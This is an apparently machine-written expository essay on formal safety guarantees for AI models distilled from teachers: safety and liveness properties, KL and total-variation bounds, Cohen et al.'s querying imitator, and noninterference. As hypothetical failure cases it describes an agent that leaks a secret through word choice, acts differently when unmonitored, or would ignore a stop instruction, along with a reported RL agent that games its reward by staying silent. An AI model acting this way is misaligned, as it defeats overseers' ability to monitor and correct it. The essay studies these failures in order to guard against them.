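# Safety properties that are not probabilities of trajectory events

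## Trajectories, events and a student trained to copy a teacher

Many requirements on an AI system concern what may happen while it runs, such as that it delete no file without permission or that it answer every request. An engineer can write such a requirement as a limit on a probability, and a network that copies a safe system closely enough will nearly meet the same limit. Other requirements can't be written as a single probability of something happening. A firm may want a secret to have no effect on what the system writes, or want the system to be ready to obey a stop instruction even if nobody ever gives one. A copy can therefore behave almost exactly like the original and still lack a property people valued in it. The theory comes mostly from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying, and formal verification, the practice of proving facts about programs.

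Suppose a small firm uses a language model as an office agent. The agent can read, write and delete files on a shared drive and send messages to staff and customers. One file is a confidential record of whether a certain employee is about to lose their job. Staff can send the agent a stop instruction, after which it should do nothing further. A large model has done this work for years without trouble, and the firm now wants a smaller, cheaper one that behaves the same way.

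### Policies, environments and trajectories

The agent alternates between taking actions, such as sending a message, opening a file or waiting, and receiving observations, such as a file's contents, a customer's reply or a stop instruction. The sequence of actions and observations in one run is a *trajectory* (in formal verification, a trace or an execution). The *history* at a given moment is the trajectory up to that moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. The *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after a history and the latest action.

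Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, work with these definitions in a very general form. Both rules may depend on the whole history, and the environment never restarts, so a mistake on the first day can shape everything after it. Write π for the policy, μ for the environment and hₜ for the history before step t. The probability of a trajectory τ is then a product:

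P(τ) = π(a₁ | h₁) × μ(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × μ(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × …

Suppose the firm asks the agent to tidy a folder. With probability 0.99 the agent asks the folder's owner for permission to delete an old file, and with probability 0.01 it deletes the file without asking. The owner agrees half the time. If the owner agrees, the agent deletes the file. If the owner refuses, the agent leaves the file alone with probability 0.98 and deletes it anyway with probability 0.02. The trajectory "ask, no, delete" has probability 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0099.

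If the owner always agrees, the agent's policy still includes a 0.02 chance of deleting after a refusal, but raising that chance to 1 would not change the distribution over trajectories. A policy and an environment together determine that distribution, but different policies can produce the same distribution in the same environment.

For a language model, the smallest action is one token, a word or part of a word, and the history is the prompt plus the tokens so far. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the probability of a response as the product of its next-token probabilities, and warns that mixing two policies at every token is different from picking one of them at the start. For example, one policy might always write "10" and then "a.m.", and another "2" and then "p.m.", regardless of the earlier tokens. Tossing a fair coin once to pick a policy gives "10 a.m." or "2 p.m.",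 but tossing it at every token gives "10 p.m." a quarter of the time, which neither policy would write.

### Copying a teacher

The *teacher* is the policy to be copied, and the *student* is the network trained to copy it. Cohen and colleagues call them the demonstrator and the imitator. This kind of training is called imitation learning, and when the teacher is itself a trained network, it is usually called distillation. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) describes distillation as training an agent to match the teacher's probabilities for each action in each state. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training an initially weaker model to imitate its outputs. They usually do this to get a model that is cheaper to run.

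A student trained only on the teacher's histories may do badly once its own small errors lead to histories unlike those it was trained on. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own responses. At every point in a response, the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them (*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, 2026). Developers increasingly use the method in the later stages of training large language models, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026).

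If the teacher almost never does some harmful thing, and the student does everything with nearly the same probability as the teacher, then the student should almost never do it either. Cohen and colleagues likewise describe the purpose of imitation as making events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. This transfer of safety matters most when people have good reason to trust the teacher but cannot afford to run it.

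Some teachers in industrial control have been proved safe. A model predictive controller plans several moves ahead by solving an optimisation problem, makes the first move, and then plans again from the new state. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, first designed such a controller to stay safe and stable even if something disturbed its output by up to a fixed amount ε. They then trained a student network whose output differs from the controller's by less than ε, so the proof of safety and stability also covers the student.

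Bounding the error at states outside the training data is the hard part. The bound uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Let L₁ and L₂ be those constants for the controller and the network, and let ε₀ be the largest error on the training data. At a distance d from a training point, the error is at most ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)d, provided the controller varies smoothly between the two points. For a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of ε = 0.05 at any state and ε₀ = 0.01 on the training data, with constants of about 3.15 and 3.5. Every state therefore needed a training point within 0.04 / 6.65, or about 0.006, and covering the space took 6.4 million points. The average decision time fell from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds, and the network violated no constraints in 16,000 evaluations. However,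 the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method is far from practical for anything like an office agent. The certificate also depends on the accuracy of the controller's constant, which in this example was estimated numerically from 10,000 points.

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows what can go wrong without such a bound. It chooses among five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, by looking up the answer in certified tables. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations and takes 944 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that neural network copies, small enough for existing aircraft hardware, performed as well as the original table in simulation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision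 Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the standard set of 45 networks with the tables, situation by situation. The networks gave the same advisory as the tables in 92% to 99% of cases where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it was a turn.

The two findings need not conflict. A weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a disagreement but may still avoid the collision. Simulated flights also weight situations by how often they come up, while the later comparison counted each one equally. But a high average score can hide poor copying in the rare situations the system exists to handle. Boniol and colleagues also found that the tables themselves break several rules that earlier researchers had proved for some of the networks, so a proof about the copy need not hold for the original. They avoided approximation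 by storing the table's decisions exactly, as a graph of yes-or-no tests, in under 3 megabytes. That works for a finite table but not for the office agent, because nobody could list its possible histories.

Sometimes the scarce resource is a person's time. Cohen and colleagues simulated an adviser who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop seeming right to them. Their imitator queried the adviser for help whenever its leading guesses about the adviser's policy differed enough. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client quit.

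### Events, safety and liveness

An *event* is a set of trajectories. For example, the event "a client quits" is the set of all trajectories in which a client quits. In the tidying example, the event "the agent deletes the file without permission" contains two trajectories, "delete" and "ask, no, delete". Its probability is 0.01 + 0.0099 = 0.0199, or about 2%. For runs that never end, Cohen and colleagues build events from cylinder sets, each of which contains all the trajectories that begin with a given past.

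Formal verification sorts sets of trajectories into two basic kinds. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called a statement that something will not happen a safety property, and a statement that something must happen a liveness property. In one of the paper's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. One safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer. Lamport later traced the two kinds of property to Robert Floyd's work on programs that run once and finish. Floyd had proved that a program can end only with a correct result, and separately that it does end. Lamport needed broader notions because few programs with several processes are supposed to end.

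Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined safety and liveness exactly in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that finishes repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set P of executions.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite initial part α such that αβ lies outside P for every continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

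An agent violates a safety property at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property, by contrast, can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour. "Safety" is a technical term here and does not imply that a violation is harmful. For example, "the agent never uses a semicolon" is a safety property.

One safety event for the office agent is that no message it sends contains the text of the confidential record. A trajectory that violates this does so at a particular message, which nobody can unsend. A liveness event is that every request eventually gets a reply. However long a customer has waited, the reply may still come. Adding a deadline, such as a reply within an hour, turns this into a safety property, because the hour runs out at a definite moment. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses similar examples.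 Its safety property is that a system never writes to the network after reading a file, and its liveness property is that the system eventually serves every request.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, the firm might require the agent to ask for approval eventually, which is a liveness property, and to change no files before it asks, which is a safety property. An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property.

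Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the set of executions whose every finite beginning can be continued into an execution in P. The liveness part contains the executions in P and those outside the safety part, so the executions in both parts are exactly those in P. The liveness part is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. Either some continuation is in P, or none is, in which case every continuation falls outside the safety part and so belongs to the liveness part.

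In verification, a property is a set of trajectories, and a system satisfies it when all its possible executions lie in the set. For a policy that acts at random, one can instead ask how probable the set is. This question makes sense for both safety and liveness properties. Every safety property has a probability, but the definition of liveness also allows sets too irregular to have one. Requirements like "every request eventually gets a reply" do have probabilities, because they are built from countably many conditions on finite histories.

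### Three wishes that no single event expresses

The firm also wants the confidential record to have no influence on the agent's messages, which requires more than keeping the record's text out of them. For example, the agent might write "See you at three" if the record lists the employee as staying and "See you at 3" if it lists the employee as leaving. Someone reading a single trajectory could find no fault in either message, but a colleague who knew of the habit could infer the secret. Finding the fault requires comparing trajectories. The firm's requirement is an example of noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to what an uncleared observer sees. Clarkson and Schneider point out that whether one trace is acceptable under noninterference depends on which other traces the system can produce. The firm can still state its requirement in terms of probabilities,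 by requiring that each message have the same probability whatever the record contains. But this is a relation among many probabilities, whereas each of the earlier requirements limits only one.

The firm also wants an agent that would stop if told to, but in an ordinary year nobody tells it to stop. The event "a stop instruction arrives and the agent carries on" then has probability zero both for an obedient agent and for one that would ignore the instruction. As with the owner who always agrees, the two agents differ only in what their policies prescribe after a history that never occurs.

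Finally, the agent should act the same when nobody is watching. It might check each invoice twice while a supervisor has the monitoring page open, and once otherwise. Either habit might be acceptable alone, but the firm wants them to match, so this requirement is again a comparison between the two. If the firm has recorded only supervised runs, it also has the same difficulty as with the stop instruction, because its records don't include the unsupervised histories it needs.

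### How far apart two distributions are

Saying that a student copies its teacher closely requires a measure of closeness. Let P be the teacher's distribution over trajectories and Q the student's, in the same environment. We cut trajectories off after a fixed number of steps so that each has its own probability. The *support* of a distribution is the set of trajectories with positive probability under it.

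*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions whose supports do not overlap:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|

*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of a logarithm of a ratio, and its value depends on whose trajectories supply the average. Forward KL averages over the teacher's, reverse KL over the student's:

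forward: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

reverse: KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(τ) log [Q(τ) / P(τ)]

Suppose a task has only two outcomes: the agent either keeps a file or deletes it. The teacher deletes it with probability 0.01 and the student with probability 0.10. The total variation distance is 0.09. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.10), or about 0.071. Reverse KL is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.01), or about 0.144. The table adds two cases in which one of the policies never deletes the file.

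| Teacher deletes | Student deletes | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 |

Reverse KL is infinite if the student has any chance, however small, of doing something the teacher never does, and forward KL is infinite if the teacher has any chance of doing something the student never does. In either case, the behavior adds little to the total variation distance if it is rare.

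The direction of the KL divergence affects the student's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, so a student with limited capacity tends to spread its probability across everything the teacher might do. Reverse KL penalises tokens that are unlikely under the teacher and ignores options the student never produces, which pushes the student to copy one of the teacher's behaviours and neglect the others. The experiments in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* support this. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher, whether the practice text came from the teacher or the student. The source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller than the direction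 did.

Standard on-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL divergence at each token of the student's own responses. Cohen and colleagues bound KL in the same direction for their imitator. This direction is useful for safety because a student with finite reverse KL cannot do anything the teacher would never do, though it may omit some of what the teacher does.

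## What close trajectory distributions guarantee, and for how long

Suppose a student's total variation distance from its teacher is 0.001 over one working day. By definition, no event in that day differs in probability between the student and the teacher by more than 0.001. In *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, Chen and Kiefer (2014) note that when the set of possible trajectories is countable, the difference reaches its maximum on the set of trajectories that are at least as probable under the first distribution as under the second.

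The firm therefore doesn't have to list before training the events it cares about. The limit also applies to the consequences of a run. If a customer's decision to complain depends only on the trajectory, the chance of a complaint changes by at most 0.001. If a day's losses always lie between zero and $1 million, the expected loss changes by at most $1,000. Without a cap on losses, the expected loss could change by any amount, because the extra 0.001 of probability could fall on an arbitrarily expensive event.

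### Adding up the mismatch step by step

Training usually works with the KL divergence between action probabilities, so the firm needs a way to get from there to the distance between whole trajectories. Pinsker's inequality covers one part of the route. With natural logarithms, which measure KL divergence in nats,

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL / 2),

and the KL divergence may run in either direction. The other part is the chain rule. Write π for the teacher's policy and σ for the student's, and take the logarithm of the ratio P(τ)/Q(τ). Both probabilities are products, and both contain the same factors for the observations, because teacher and student act in the same environment. Those factors cancel. What remains is a sum of terms log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / σ(aₜ | hₜ)], and averaging it over the teacher's trajectories gives

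KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(h) × KL(π(· | h) ‖ σ(· | h)),

where the sum runs over all histories h after which the agent has to act. The divergence at each history counts in proportion to how often the teacher reaches that history. For reverse KL the weights are the student's probabilities Q(h), and the two policies change places.

In the tidying example, suppose the owner refuses one request in a thousand. After a refusal, the teacher deletes the file anyway with probability 0.02, and the student with probability 0.5. The divergence at that history is about 0.60 nats, but the teacher reaches it with probability 0.99 × 0.001, so it adds about 0.0006 nats to the total. The student would add about as much by deleting without asking just under 1.4% of the time, compared with the teacher's 1%. If the owner never refuses, the history has weight zero, and the total divergence is the same whether the student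 would delete after every refusal or after none.

Now suppose the forward divergence averages 10⁻⁶ nats per step over a run of 1,000 steps, for a total of 0.001. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to about 2.2%. For an event that is impossible under the teacher, a sharper limit is available. Sort the trajectories into those inside the event and those outside it. Sorting can't increase KL divergence, and all of the teacher's probability lies outside. If the student gives the event probability q, then log [1/(1 − q)] ≤ KL, or

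q ≤ 1 − e^(−KL).

For a total of 0.001 nats, that is about 0.1%. The table shows both limits for longer runs with the same average mismatch per step.

| Steps | Total forward KL | Limit for any event (Pinsker) | Limit for an event impossible under the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 71% | 63% |

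A student reaches the figures in the last column if it has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the forbidden action at each step and otherwise copies the teacher perfectly.

If the reverse KL is finite, events that are impossible under the teacher are also impossible under the student, however long the run. The guarantee is weaker for events that are merely rare. With a total reverse KL of 0.001 nats, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the teacher could have a chance of almost one in 10,000 under the student. That would make the event nearly 100,000 times as likely but barely affect the total variation distance.

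### When the condition is rare

People often care about what an agent does in a particular situation, such as a failure of the shared drive. Suppose the environment alone decides whether the drive fails, so that the failure C has the same probability p under teacher and student. Let ε be the total variation distance between them. For any event A,

|P(A | C) − Q(A | C)| = |P(A and C) − Q(A and C)| / p ≤ ε / p.

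With ε = 0.001 and a drive that fails in one run in ten, the student's behaviour during failures can differ from the teacher's by at most 0.01. If the drive fails in one run in 1,000, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The student could then match the teacher exactly in ordinary runs and, whenever the drive fails, do something the teacher would never do, and its distance from the teacher would still be only 0.001. If the agent's behaviour affects whether condition C arises, the student's and teacher's probabilities of C may differ by up to ε, and the limit becomes 2ε/p, where p is now the teacher's probability of C.

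Moving to a new environment can make a rare condition common. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a student trained in one environment and used in another that responds differently to actions, such as a car that learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads and then has to drive in a blizzard. If the new environment leads to states that the expert never visited in the old one, the usual guarantees become vacuous, even with unlimited training data, because the data do not determine what the expert would have done in those states.

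### An imitator that asks when its candidates disagree

A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from one in a billion to 1% are about the same size in total variation. Cohen and colleagues argue that the second is far more worrying, because people tend to keep the worst outcomes very improbable. They therefore designed their imitator so that very unlikely events provably stay unlikely, with no assumption about how bad those events are.

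1. The imitator starts with a countable list of candidate policies, each with a positive prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator choose an action.
2. At each step it ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives, and takes the action with that probability.
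4. If the kept candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose two candidates remain in the tidying example. One asks the owner for permission with probability 0.99 and deletes with probability 0.01. The other asks with probability 0.90 and deletes with probability 0.10. The imitator then asks with probability 0.90, deletes with probability 0.01, and refers the decision to the demonstrator with probability 0.09.

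Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, θₜ the probability of a query at step t, and |A| the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 limits the querying:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The imitator may keep querying forever, but the queries must become rarer for the sum to stay finite. By Theorem 2, the true policy stays among the kept candidates at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. The other three theorems are about the runs in which it does. In those runs, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 bounds the reverse KL divergence over the first t steps by an amount that grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step falls towards zero, though the total may keep growing.

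Theorem 5, which Cohen and colleagues call "Preserving Unlikeliness", concerns any event B in the first t steps. Let b be its probability when the demonstrator acts throughout, and let x = (t²s / 27b)^(1/3). The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true policy stays among the kept candidates is at most

t²s / (27 [log x − log log(1 + x)]³).

As b shrinks to zero, so does this limit, though only about as fast as 1/(log 1/b)³.

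The proof starts from the minimum in the third step, which ensures that the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action by itself, provided the true policy is among the kept candidates. A query adds at most θₜ times the demonstrator's probability, so each action is at most 1 + θₜ times as likely as under the demonstrator. Multiplying these factors over the steps limits how much more likely a whole trajectory can be. For example, with a query probability of 1% at each of 100 steps, the factor is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The final result is weaker because Theorem 1 limits querying only on average, and a very unlikely event could consist of just the runs where the imitator queries far more than usual.

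The theorems assume that the true policy is on the list of candidates. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since no computer model captures a person exactly. Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. The chosen α must be well below w, which nobody knows in advance, and a smaller α makes s much larger. Researchers dispute how many queries it takes to eliminate treacherous candidates, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a moment they select.

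The restaurant simulation, in which no client quit, shows that results in practice can be much better than these limits guarantee. Each of the three clients wants each of four features, such as a Michelin star, with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other pattern more than 100 times as well as the one the client wants. Requests arrive at three in eight steps, or about 12,300 times per run, and the imitator asked for help with an average of 487 of them, about 4%.

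This success doesn't follow from the theorems. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all candidates start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum in Theorem 1 can never exceed the number of steps. Theorem 5 gives a limit below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The guarantee is strong, however, for an event that the demonstrator would never cause. Such an event can happen only if the true policy drops off the list, which has a probability of at most α/w, or about five in a billion.

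Goel and colleagues use disagreement similarly, but as a signal for the student to stop. The student follows one policy that fits the training data, compares it at each step with a small set of others that also fit, called validators, and halts at the first disagreement. For deterministic policies, 100 validators are enough to stop no later than the first departure from the expert in about 99% of the recorded test runs, however long the runs are and however many policies fit the data. The method needs recordings of the states the expert passes through in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. It also gives no assurance about situations missing from those recordings.

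### Copying from recordings

The most common way to train a student is behaviour cloning, in which it learns to predict the actions in recordings of the teacher. Older theory gave only weak guarantees for long tasks. If the student picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step and never recovers from a mistake, an error at step t spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected loss over H steps is up to about εH². In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid the factor H² in general, even if the learner can consult the expert while practising. They built tasks with states that the learner may never see in training, where it can only guess what the expert would do.

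Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained a limit in which the length of the task need not appear. They compare whole trajectories using the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

and total variation is never larger than D. Suppose the firm has n recorded runs and a finite set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the teacher. It picks the candidate under which the recorded actions are most probable, which is also the aim of ordinary language model training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

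D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, D² is at most about 0.0037, so the student's and teacher's probabilities for any event differ by at most about 6 percentage points. With a million recordings, they differ by at most about 0.6 points. If the teacher never acts at random, there is a tighter limit. The probability that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in a run is at most 4D², which is about 1.5% with 10,000 recordings and 0.015% with a million.

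The two results are compatible because Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for each step of the task. The number of candidate policies then grows with the task's length, so the limit depends on length again through log|Π|. A neural network normally uses the same weights at every step, so the number of candidate policies need not grow this way. Foster and colleagues tested students on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that performance relative to the expert got no worse as the runs became longer.

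This optimism doesn't extend to tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel. In these tasks a student almost never reproduces the teacher's action exactly, so comparing the probabilities of exact trajectories is of little use. Each small error also moves the system to a slightly different state, where the next error may push it further away. *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that in some such systems the error grows exponentially with the length of the run, whatever learning method is used on ordinary recordings. It proves that two changes can prevent this. In systems that are stable by themselves, the student can plan several actions at a time and carry them out without checking the state in between. In less stable systems, the teacher can add random noise to the actions while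 recording, so that the recordings include recoveries from small errors.

The teacher may also be a flawed version of the policy people want. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher that follows a good policy at each step with probability 1 − η and some other policy with probability η. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, only about one run in 23,000 has no lapses, so a student can match this teacher very closely without being close to the good policy. They proved that the number of recordings cloning needs to match the good policy's performance grows exponentially with the length of the task. With on-policy distillation from the same teacher, the number of runs needed grows only polynomially. In their experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, a version of on-policy distillation designed for noisy teachers did better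 than cloning when the noise was high.

### A penalty for leaving a learned copy

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. To keep the model from drifting into strange behaviour, they add a penalty for its KL divergence from an earlier model. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask what this penalty achieves when the earlier model has only learned to imitate people the developers trust.

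There are now three policies, and KL divergence does not obey a triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never delete a file without permission, while the learned copy and the new model both do so with probability 0.01. The forward divergence from the people to the copy is about 0.01 nats, which would be an excellent training result. The divergence from the copy to the new model is zero, but the reverse divergence, from the new model to the people, is infinite because the new model sometimes does something the people never do.

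In the example, the new model only repeats the copy's mistake. Cohen and colleagues show that a reward-seeking model can make such mistakes far more common while diverging little from the copy. Their argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that averages the predictions of all computable policies, giving shorter programs more weight. For any of these policies and any simple event that has never happened, the average also includes a second policy that acts like the first until the event occurs and then pursues the highest possible reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. Both make the same predictions until the event, so no earlier data can change this ratio. After the event, the imitator must still give reward-seeking behaviour a weight of about 2^(−Δ), so the new model can adopt that behaviour permanently with a total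 divergence of about Δ bits.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the pupil's replies had a positive tone. The agent could diverge from the original Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated these empty replies as neutral, which gave the agent a steady half of the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowed divergence on the first few replies. Staying silent after that added almost no divergence, because the original model assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

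A divergence allowance of 10 nats can make a behaviour with a probability of one in 22,026 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data featured a teacher who kept answering with silence. The agent therefore probably diverged more from the human writers than from the model that had learned from them. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. With the same total allowance, silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, even though the divergence per token was lower, so the total over a run is a better guide to this kind of risk than the average per token.

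A limit on total variation would be even worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the copy is perfect. As a remedy, they propose measuring the penalty from the imitator that gives each action the lowest probability any of its candidate policies assigns. As long as the demonstrator's true policy remains among the candidates, these probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's. A model within a given KL divergence of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator. When they wrote, nobody knew how to build a practical version for large language models. An agent that uses this imitator must also sometimes decline to act.

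### Long runs

The earlier table shows a small mismatch becoming serious over a million steps. Over an unlimited run, it can become as large as possible. Suppose the teacher never enters a certain failure state, while the student enters it with probability δ at each step and never leaves. The student then fails within t steps with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. If δ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 steps would probably miss the problem, since the student fails in only about one such test in a thousand. But if the student runs forever, it fails with probability 1, so the safety event "the agent never fails" has probability 1 under the teacher and 0 under the student.

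The same can happen to liveness. If the failure is that the agent stops answering requests, the probability that it keeps answering them forever also drops from 1 to 0. Restarting the agent every 1,000 steps does not reduce the expected number of failures per start, but it limits the effect of each failure to the rest of one run. Over 1,000 such runs, there is still a 63% chance of at least one failure.

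*Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (Banse, Abate and Jungers, 2025) cites a general result about labelled Markov chains, which move at random between a finite number of states and show an observer a label for each. If two chains match to within δ at every step, in a precise sense, the total variation distance between the distributions of their first k labels is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. Over infinite runs the distance can equal 1 however small δ is, so it would be a poor way to compare a learned driving policy with a human driver, which is the paper's example. Banse, Abate and Jungers prefer a weighted sum of the distances over all horizons, with less weight on later ones. With two possible labels, each extra step counts half as much as the one before. This sum stays small when the chains are close, but it gives little information about the distant future. A value of one in a million guarantees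 errors below 1% for only the first 14 steps.

Even without a failure state, a small difference in each message can lead to a large difference in an event's probability over the long run. Suppose the teacher chooses between two equally good greetings by tossing a fair coin, and the student uses the first with probability 0.501. Over 1,000 messages, no event's probability differs by more than about 3 percentage points. Over an infinite run, the first greeting's share converges with probability 1 to 0.5 for the teacher and to 0.501 for the student. The event "the share tends to one half", which is a liveness property, therefore has probability 1 for the teacher and 0 for the student.

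Kakutani's 1948 dichotomy theorem explains when this happens for independent steps at which both agents have the same possible actions. If the squared Hellinger distances at the individual steps have a finite sum, any event that is certain under one agent is certain under the other. If the sum is infinite, some event is certain under the teacher and has probability zero under the student. Any fixed mismatch makes the sum infinite. In the greeting example, a gap that shrank in proportion to 1/t would give a finite sum, while one that shrank in proportion to 1/√t would not. When actions depend on history, cases between these two can occur. For example, a student that fails at the first step with probability 0.3 and otherwise copies the teacher perfectly stays at a total variation distance of 0.3.

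A distance of 1 covers both the harmless greeting and the permanent failure, but work on Markov chains helps to tell them apart. Chen and Kiefer prove that two chains have distance 1 exactly when some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other, and they give an efficient algorithm to check this. They also describe two chains at distance 1 for which no such event is ω-regular. The ω-regular events are those that a machine with finite memory can recognise, and they include most requirements that engineers verify, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". In a finite chain, whether an ω-regular event is certain depends only on which moves are possible, not on their exact probabilities. In the greeting example, both agents can use both greetings, so the same ω-regular events are certain for both. This guarantee doesn't cover the failure example, because the student can make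 a move that the teacher cannot. A student can also lose a liveness property by leaving out a move, such as the one that sends the reply.

Testing can expose some of these differences but not others. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends the definitions of safety and liveness to requirements on probabilities. The requirement that an agent have at most a 2% probability of deleting a file without permission is a safety property. If the true probability is higher, some finite set of finite runs containing such a deletion has a combined probability above 2%, which proves the violation. The requirement that a reply eventually come with probability at least one half is a liveness property, because no finite part of the agent's behaviour can refute it.

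### Three ways out of the guarantee

For a fixed number of steps in an unchanged environment, the firm can set a limit on the probability of any event and expect a close student to come near meeting it. Some requirements, such as noninterference, fall outside this guarantee because they concern the whole distribution rather than one event. Suppose the confidential record lists the employee as leaving in one run in 1,000. The teacher always writes "three", but the student writes "3" in those runs and "three" in all others. The distance between their distributions is only 0.001, yet the student reveals the planned departure every time there is one. Restricting the student to what the teacher might do doesn't rule out leaks, because the student's choice between two permitted wordings can also reveal the secret.

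Other requirements concern histories of probability zero. For example, if nobody ever sends a stop instruction, histories containing one have no weight in the chain rule, and the limit ε/p is undefined because p = 0. More recordings of the same kind can't help, because none of them contains the instruction.

A requirement may also concern properties of the network other than its policy. Two networks with different weights can give every action the same probability after every possible history, including histories that never occur. If the firm later trains both on the same new examples, they may change in different ways. Before that training, the total variation and KL divergence between them are zero in any environment the firm might use to compare them, because both measures depend only on the probabilities.

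## Properties that compare trajectories with one another

The office agent that leaks the confidential record by choosing between "three" and "3" produces no trajectory that looks wrong by itself. Clarkson and Schneider built a general theory of requirements that concern several trajectories together. They mostly leave probabilities aside and represent a system by the set T of trajectories it can produce. For a policy that runs for a fixed number of steps in a given environment, T is the support of the resulting distribution over trajectories.

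### Sets of trajectories and sets of systems

A system with trajectory set T satisfies a *trajectory property* P, such as a safety or liveness property, if all its trajectories lie in P (T ⊆ P). A *hyperproperty* is a set H of sets of trajectories, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Each member of H is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system.

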